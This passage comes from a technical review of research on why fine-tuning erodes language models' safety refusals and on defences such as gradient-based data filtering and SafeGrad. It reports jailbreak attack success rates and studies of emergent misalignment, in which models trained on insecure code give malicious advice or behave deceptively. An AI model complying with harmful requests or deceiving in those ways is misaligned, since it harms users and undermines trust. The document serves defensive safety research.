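Kim and colleagues go further and argue that poor training settings, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. They varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation steps, and number of epochs. They trained longer at the gentler settings to check that those models had not just learned less. For Llama-2-7b-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly, the best settings cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score fell from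 4.98 to 4.67. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the attack success rate stayed high however long they trained.

These results show that much of the damage in Llama-2 is avoidable, but settings may not be the whole cause, since the best settings still left Qwen2.5 at 13.3% and Phi-3 at 18.3%. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), no learning rate between 0.0002 and 0.00001 gave a net improvement in safety. For Gemma-2-2B, the success rate of attacks rose from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and to 19.8% with full fine-tuning. That training was meant to make the models safer, so its data were unlike an ordinary customer's. Fraser and colleagues point out that few studies of safety erosion vary the learning rate.

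Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the weights, which brought the rate down to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

The paper attributes the method's success to the influence of the original weights, but the formula as printed can't preserve much of that influence. With the paper's preferred $\eta = 0.25$, the original weights' share of the average after ten steps is $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million. The method may work for some other reason, such as smoothing out the last few steps.

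Their most informative result for the drift explanation comes from the instruction dataset Orca. Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 0% after training on 15,000 Orca examples and 0.2% after 50,000, and its MT-Bench scores were similar to or better than those after training on Alpaca and Dolly. If moving the weights were enough to break refusals, Orca should have broken them too. The training recipe probably determines how far the weights move, and the data in which direction. That would also fit *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, where ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights steadily towards those of a harmful model.

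### A narrow route to refusal

Guo and colleagues favour an account in which a model learns to recognise harmful content during pre-training, and safety training then connects that recognition to refusing. On this account, fine-tuning breaks the connection but leaves the recognition intact. This fits the results of Cao and colleagues, whose probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests in models that had stopped refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a similar division for political content, where learned routing connects detecting a topic to deciding how to respond.

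Researchers disagree about where the connection lies and why it is fragile. Guo and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix for each block of weights, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals, and took its largest eigenvalue as a measure of sharpness. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's feed-forward output matrix. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions and fine-tuned it on harmless examples in the same way. Sharpness measured on the correct science answers rose only 1.2-fold.

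A rise in sharpness could result from losing refusals rather than cause the loss. Suppose a model refuses with probability $p$ and otherwise complies. For a refusal target, the squared gradient with respect to the score that decides between the two is $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.90, this grows a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. The exact Fisher value, $p(1-p)$, still grows ninefold. Science answers stayed mostly correct, so one would expect a much smaller rise there. This effect can't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

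The models' behaviour gives the sharpness explanation mixed support. Extra safety training made most layers much flatter, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the attack success rate to 59.6% in the Llama with the most safety training, compared with 75.4% in the original. ASAM, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, lowered the original Llama's rate to 63.3%. It helped Qwen2.5 more, lowering its rate from 63.6% to 32.7%.

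Guo and colleagues then used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through the safe model and its fine-tuned version, and copied the safe model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned one just before the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which the safe model favoured refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer is the main cause of the collapse.

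The test is weaker than it sounds because, after the final layer, a model only rescales the activation and converts it into a score for each possible token. Copying that activation nearly copies the output, so the effect would be near 100% wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Patching only what the final layer adds would be a fairer test. The study also converted the activations of earlier layers into token scores, which is more useful. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for complying words rose earlier and went higher, so fine-tuning had evidently not erased the tendency to refuse.

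Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, also finds a route from detection to refusal but places its start in an intermediate layer. In three models, a small component there triggers refusal and later components amplify the signal. Disabling the trigger suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. In Qwen3-8B, the trigger accounts for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output, so methods that start from the output can easily miss it. Frank did not study how fine-tuning stops models from refusing, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the damage begins where it is most visible.

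### Why quick recovery proves little

Broken refusals are easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They infer that the model keeps its knowledge of what is harmful and that only the link between that knowledge and refusal is broken. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it.

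However, the effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence for this. A similar opening worked just as well in the base model that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested, which had no safety training. Apologetic openings lead to refusals in ordinary text, so the effect doesn't depend on an intact safety mechanism.

Quick recovery doesn't count against gradient conflict either. In *Safety at One Shot*, openly harmful training raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate to 95.5%, and ten passes over a single refusal brought it down to 0%. That training almost certainly conflicted with refusals, yet the model recovered just as easily. The benchmarks Guo and colleagues ran after recovery were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

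### Does safety have directions of its own?

Ponkshe and colleagues dispute that refusals depend on a separate set of weight directions that a developer could protect while letting everything else change. They found that the strongest directions of alignment training amplified mathematical skill and harmfulness alike, and had only a small advantage over random directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on 4,000 harmful examples raised the average harm grade from 2.80 to 4.07 out of 5. Keeping only the part of that update along the strongest three quarters of the alignment directions gave a grade of 3.66, and keeping the part along equally many random directions gave 3.56.

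Activations showed the same lack of separation. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded them for 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful prompts. They measured how far the main directions of variation overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions for two datasets. The value is 0 if the directions are all at right angles and 1 if one set contains the other. The two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics.

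High overlap doesn't rule out a narrow route to refusal, though. Two clouds of points can spread out equally in the same hundred directions, with one cloud shifted well to the side along one of them. Their overlap is 1, yet a single threshold along that direction separates them. Linear probes, such as those of Cao and colleagues, separate classes this way. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) similarly argues that two behaviours can have separate directions even when they share neurons. It reports an average absolute cosine of only about 0.13 between the directions for reasoning and safety.

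The weight results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers rank directions differently. Ponkshe and colleagues rank them by how much training changed the weights, while Guo and colleagues rank them by how strongly refusals respond to a change. A direction can matter greatly for refusals even if safety training moved the weights only slightly along it. And even if refusals depend on only a few directions, other skills may depend on them too.

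Finding the right directions may still be difficult. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that safety regions identified from different datasets did not converge on the same weights. But *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defence that appears to avoid the trade-off. It restricts weight changes so that they barely alter the activations that harmful prompts produce, and setting the restriction took only 200 to 300 such prompts. Without it, the harm score rose from 3.6 to 52.0, while task accuracy hardly changed (28.0% to 28.6%). The defence derives the directions it protects from these prompts, not from the changes made by safety training, so it could work even if Ponkshe and colleagues are right that those changes contain no separate safety component.

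## Does removing the flagged examples keep models safer?

Most tests of a risk score train a model on the flagged examples and measure the damage. A developer would instead discard those examples and train on the rest. Several scores had already picked out safer subsets of small datasets such as Dolly. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tried removing flagged examples from Tulu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 939,343 examples meant to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant.

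### Compressing a gradient to 64 numbers per layer

Storing a full gradient for every example in Tulu 3 would take far too much space, so Reddy and colleagues compress the gradients with a method they call SimpleLoRIF. The gradient for one weight matrix $W$ is a sum over the tokens $t$ of the text:

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at that token and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF multiplies each $x_t$ and each $\delta_t$ by a fixed random matrix that shortens it to 32 numbers, and only then adds up the products. The full gradient never has to exist, and inner products between gradients stay the same on average. The result is a 32 by 32 matrix with 1,024 entries. SimpleLoRIF then approximates this matrix by a product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, which leaves 64 numbers to store. The similarity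 of two examples is

$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\text{layers}} (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v').$$

If $u = (1, 2)$, $v = (3, 1)$, $u' = (2, 0)$ and $v' = (1, 1)$, one layer contributes $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v') = 2 \times 4 = 8$. Writing out both matrices, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives the same answer.

The compression comes from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), whose own score also includes a curvature correction that gives less weight to gradient directions shared by many training examples. Reddy and colleagues drop the correction because they only need to rank examples, but this is a weak reason, since the correction changes the ranking as well as the size of the scores. When Li, Le and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model on subsets of its data, predictions from corrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the results, compared with 0.06 for plain inner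 products of the same gradients.

Normalising the gradients may recover much of that loss. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that filtering fine-tuning data by cosine similarity, which normalises the gradients, worked almost as well as using a curvature-corrected score. Reddy and colleagues also seem to normalise.

Using only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the groups of layers that make up the network, reduces computation the most. Gradient computation starts at the output and works backwards, so it can stop after four blocks, although the whole text must still pass forwards through the model. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing whether gradient similarity to the training problems could identify which problems in a mathematics test a model had newly learned to solve. They measured success by AUC, the probability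 that a randomly chosen newly solved problem scores higher than a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little.

Nobody has repeated that test with refusals. Li and colleagues' LARF method identified the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the most important for refusing. That layer comes well before the last four, so the best choice for safety could be different.

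With these savings, scoring takes little compute. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients in a model with only 0.6 billion weights, Qwen 3 0.6B, and processed all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, one GPU would score a customer's dataset of a thousand examples in about half a minute.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset as anchors, and no safe answers. They grouped the anchors into clusters, compared each Tulu 3 example with the average gradient of its nearest cluster, and removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores. They named the remaining data SafeTulu.

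They trained four models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives: all of Tulu 3, Tulu 3 without a random 20%, and two versions from which other filters had removed 20%. One filter was a language-model judge, Qwen 3 8B, which rated each example from 0 to 5 for how unsafe it looked. The other was the two-sided gradient score of He and colleagues, with anchors from SafeRLHF.

The table gives the ASR on harmful requests with attack text optimised against each model, averaged over three seeds.

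| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | Two-sided gradients | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, since Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 points from 47.7. The largest model had a larger relative fall of 40%, but this was fewer than five points, and random removal lowered the rate by two points. Against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation, SafeTulu lowered the rate by 3 to 7 points and again gave the lowest rate of the five for every model.

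The filter also worked for Llama and Olmo models, even though a small Qwen model computed the scores. The rankings in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also carried over to other models.

The experiment provides limited evidence about safety erosion for two reasons. Reddy and colleagues don't report attack success rates from before training, so their results show that SafeTulu produces a safer model than Tulu 3, but not how much safety either dataset removed. Both of their tests use attacks designed to defeat refusals, whereas most studies of benign fine-tuning count how often a model complies with a plain harmful request. A model can become more resistant to attacks without changing much on that measure.

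The models lost little ability when trained on SafeTulu. The largest model's score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell from 68.5% with the full dataset to 67.5% with SafeTulu, while its score on a harder general-knowledge test rose from 29.3% to 31.6%. Some of Qwen's apparent gains are doubtful because its results with the full dataset varied widely between seeds, which suggests that at least one run went badly. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu still left Qwen about as capable or slightly more capable on most tests. The small models scored close to chance on medical questions, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss.

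On harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, refusal rates after fine-tuning on SafeTulu were within 4 points of those after fine-tuning on the full dataset, so the safer models weren't simply refusing more. The two-sided filter was less reliable. It cut the small Llama model's GSM8K score from 33.4% to 23.5%, with large variation between seeds.

### How much data to remove

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B with different amounts of data removed.

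| Share removed | ASR with judge | ASR with gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Up to 10%, the two filters differ by less than the uncertainty in their averages. The gradient filter is clearly better only at 20%, where the comparison may have been unfair to the judge. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.7% of each of seven very different collections, covering mathematics, code, tables and scientific text. Reddy and colleagues interpret the similar rates among the mathematics collections as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content.

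Tie-breaking is a likelier explanation. The judge gives whole-number scores, and the researchers broke ties at the cutoff at random. If only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above zero, about three quarters of the 20% removed would have been picked at random from examples the judge rated completely safe. That would explain the even rates. The experiment therefore shows that gradients can be used to find useful examples to remove once no examples with nonzero judge scores remain, but not that they are better than the judge at finding the worst 5%.

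The gradient filter also stopped helping somewhere between 20% and 40% of the data removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that it had begun to remove data that supports safety. A developer with a different dataset would have to train several models to find that point, but the filter would still be useful if removing only 5% or 10% usually helped.

### What the filter removed

Even when the filter removed only 20% of the data, it discarded some examples that support safety. It removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak, which *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) presents as material for making models safer, and 41.0% of another safety collection, about twice the average rate. One of the discarded examples was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography.

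This is a predictable weakness of a score without safe anchors, because refusals and harmful answers to the same requests can have similar gradients. In WildJailbreak, the removed examples were 21% shorter than those the filter kept. The filter may have removed mainly curt refusals and kept those that give reasons, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

The two-sided filter did worse, which is puzzling because it should avoid this problem. He et al. had found the opposite with small groups of examples, where using only harmful anchors left very damaging examples at the bottom of the ranking. This failure may matter less here, because a filter that removes only the top fifth doesn't depend on the order at the bottom. The two filters in the Tulu 3 experiment also differed in more than their safe anchors, because only SimpleLoRIF compared examples with separate clusters of harmful answers.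 Adding safe anchors to SimpleLoRIF and changing nothing else would test whether the safe anchors caused the worse result.

Reddy and colleagues compared the words in removed and retained examples within each collection and found unexpected patterns in which ordinary examples the filter removed. The table shows how common some features were among the removed examples, relative to their collection.

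| Collection | Feature | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Error message from failed Python code | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software design | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Working code in the answer | 0.89 |
| WildChat | Conversation in English | 1.46 |

In the NuminaMath examples, the assistant typically runs code, gets an error and tries again. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such failures may be an overlooked source of damage, and that direct answers in general may teach a model to comply at once. They call the patterns suggestive because the analysis shows only a correlation. Error messages might be harmless themselves but appear in examples that are risky for another reason.

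The patterns are also inconsistent across datasets. In PersonaHub the filter tended to remove simple coding tasks, but in CodeAlpaca it tended to keep answers with working code and remove general discussion. Reddy and colleagues point out that a proper test would be to remove only the examples with error messages and retrain.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Reddy and colleagues also tested their gradients on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more widely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace the observation to Betley and colleagues in 2025. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tune a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gives malicious advice or behaves deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code doesn't have the same effect.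 Emergent misalignment differs from the erosion caused by Alpaca or Dolly because the training answers are bad, but in both cases training on one subject changes behaviour on another.

Reddy and colleagues took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a Mistral model with 24 billion, both already misaligned by training on insecure code, and collected harmful answers that each gave to questions unrelated to coding. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. If training on insecure code pushes a model towards such answers, the insecure examples' gradients should be more similar to those of the answers than the secure examples' gradients are.

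| Model | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for the misaligned Mistral model is impressive, but the method requires both the finished weights and examples of the misbehaviour, so it can help explain what went wrong but can't predict it. Only the figures from before training measure prediction, and they are close to chance.

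The Mistral figure is also below 0.5, so the insecure code looked slightly less dangerous than the secure code. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with 6,000 examples of each kind, the choice of examples would typically move the AUC by only about 0.005. A developer who used the original Mistral model to filter this data would have removed more secure code than insecure code. Larger models don't solve the problem. The AUC for untrained Qwen coding models rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell at 32 billion.

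Reddy and colleagues argue that the link from insecure code to general malice is less direct than the one their filter relies on, which may be why the filter works without a misaligned model. That is plausible, but it means the high AUCs are weak evidence for the filter, and the evidence for SafeTulu comes from training models on it.

Removing flagged examples has modestly reduced emergent misalignment in experiments. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest gradient-based influence scores lowered this to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Each result is an average over 12 runs, so the scores do carry information about which examples contribute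 to misalignment.

The fall is small because the remaining data are still bad advice. Training on a random 5% of the dataset misaligned the model as badly as training on all of it. The scores also came from a model that had already finished training, and they usually worked less well for other models. For career advice, the scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated.

Scores based on activations can be computed before training and sometimes work well. Kowal and colleagues measured how far each training example's activations in the original model point along a direction that represents "evil" answers. One of their scores subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer, as DataShield's full formula does. The simplest version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a curvature-corrected gradient score. It filtered bad medical advice and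 offensive opinions well, but sometimes failed completely on arithmetic answers with deliberate mistakes, where the training data looked least like the eventual misbehaviour. The gradient scores were more reliable on the arithmetic data.

Filtering with activations also worked better than filtering with gradients in an experiment on real preference data, where each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines why OLMo 2 7B became more likely to answer harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 of 378,000 pairs that an activation probe ranked highest reduced the harmful answers by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge achieved.

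The probe needed about 12 GPU-hours and the gradient method 128. However, many of the highest-ranked pairs were openly problematic: the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers also built the probe from requests that the finished model had answered, so they already knew which behaviour to look for.

### Correcting conflict during training

A developer who controls the training process can keep all the data and change the updates instead. SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, computes two gradients at every step, one on the customer's data and one on a few trusted safety examples. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient with the same projection that Gradient Episodic Memory uses for a single earlier task. It then adds the safety gradient, so the step is

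$$g = \tilde g_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of safety and is normally 1.

Yi and colleagues compute the safety gradient by measuring how far the new model's answers to harmful requests have diverged from those of a frozen copy of the original model, rather than by ordinary training on refusals. At the start the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. SafeGrad therefore has nothing to correct until the model begins to drift. Its advantage over a score from the original weights is that it can respond to conflict that appears only later in training.

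Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. After ordinary training, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful requests on average. With SafeGrad the figure was 4.0%, and accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Mixing safety examples into the data instead gave an unsafe-answer rate of 3.1% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but 37.5% when 25% were. Comparing with the frozen copy also made SafeGrad work with very little safety data. With ten safety examples, the rate was 4.6%, against 31.5% when the safety gradient came from ordinary training on refusals.

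The two approaches need different things.

| | Gradient filter (SafeTulu) | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 43,469 unsafe answers | 10 to 200 safety examples |
| Models needed | A small model for scoring | A frozen copy of the original model |
| Access needed | The data, before training | Every training step |
| Cost | About 8 GPU-hours, once | 3.8 times the GPU memory-hours of ordinary training, in every run |
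| Data lost | 20% | None |

SafeGrad without the frozen copy takes roughly twice as much compute as ordinary training, while the full version takes almost four times as much. When 20% of the data was harmful, 11.7% of answers were unsafe without the frozen copy, compared with 4.4% for the full version and 54.1% for ordinary training.

The filter suits someone who publishes a dataset or trains many models on it, since the scores can be reused. SafeGrad suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because the company controls the training but may not want to discard a fifth of a customer's data. SafeGrad also removes the need to predict the damage, because it measures conflict at the current weights.

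SafeGrad's value for benign data is less certain. Yi and colleagues included harmful examples in all their main experiments, and they found almost no average conflict between purely benign data and safety examples. With so little conflict, the projection would seldom have much to remove, and most of the protection would have to come from the added safety gradient. The best evidence that removing conflict helps with benign data is still Kim and colleagues' A-GEM experiment on Dolly.

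Nobody has compared the filter and SafeGrad on the same model and data. Running SafeGrad on the whole of Tulu 3 would show which works better. Recording the batches where it found conflict would also show whether they contained unusually many of the examples that SimpleLoRIF had flagged in advance.
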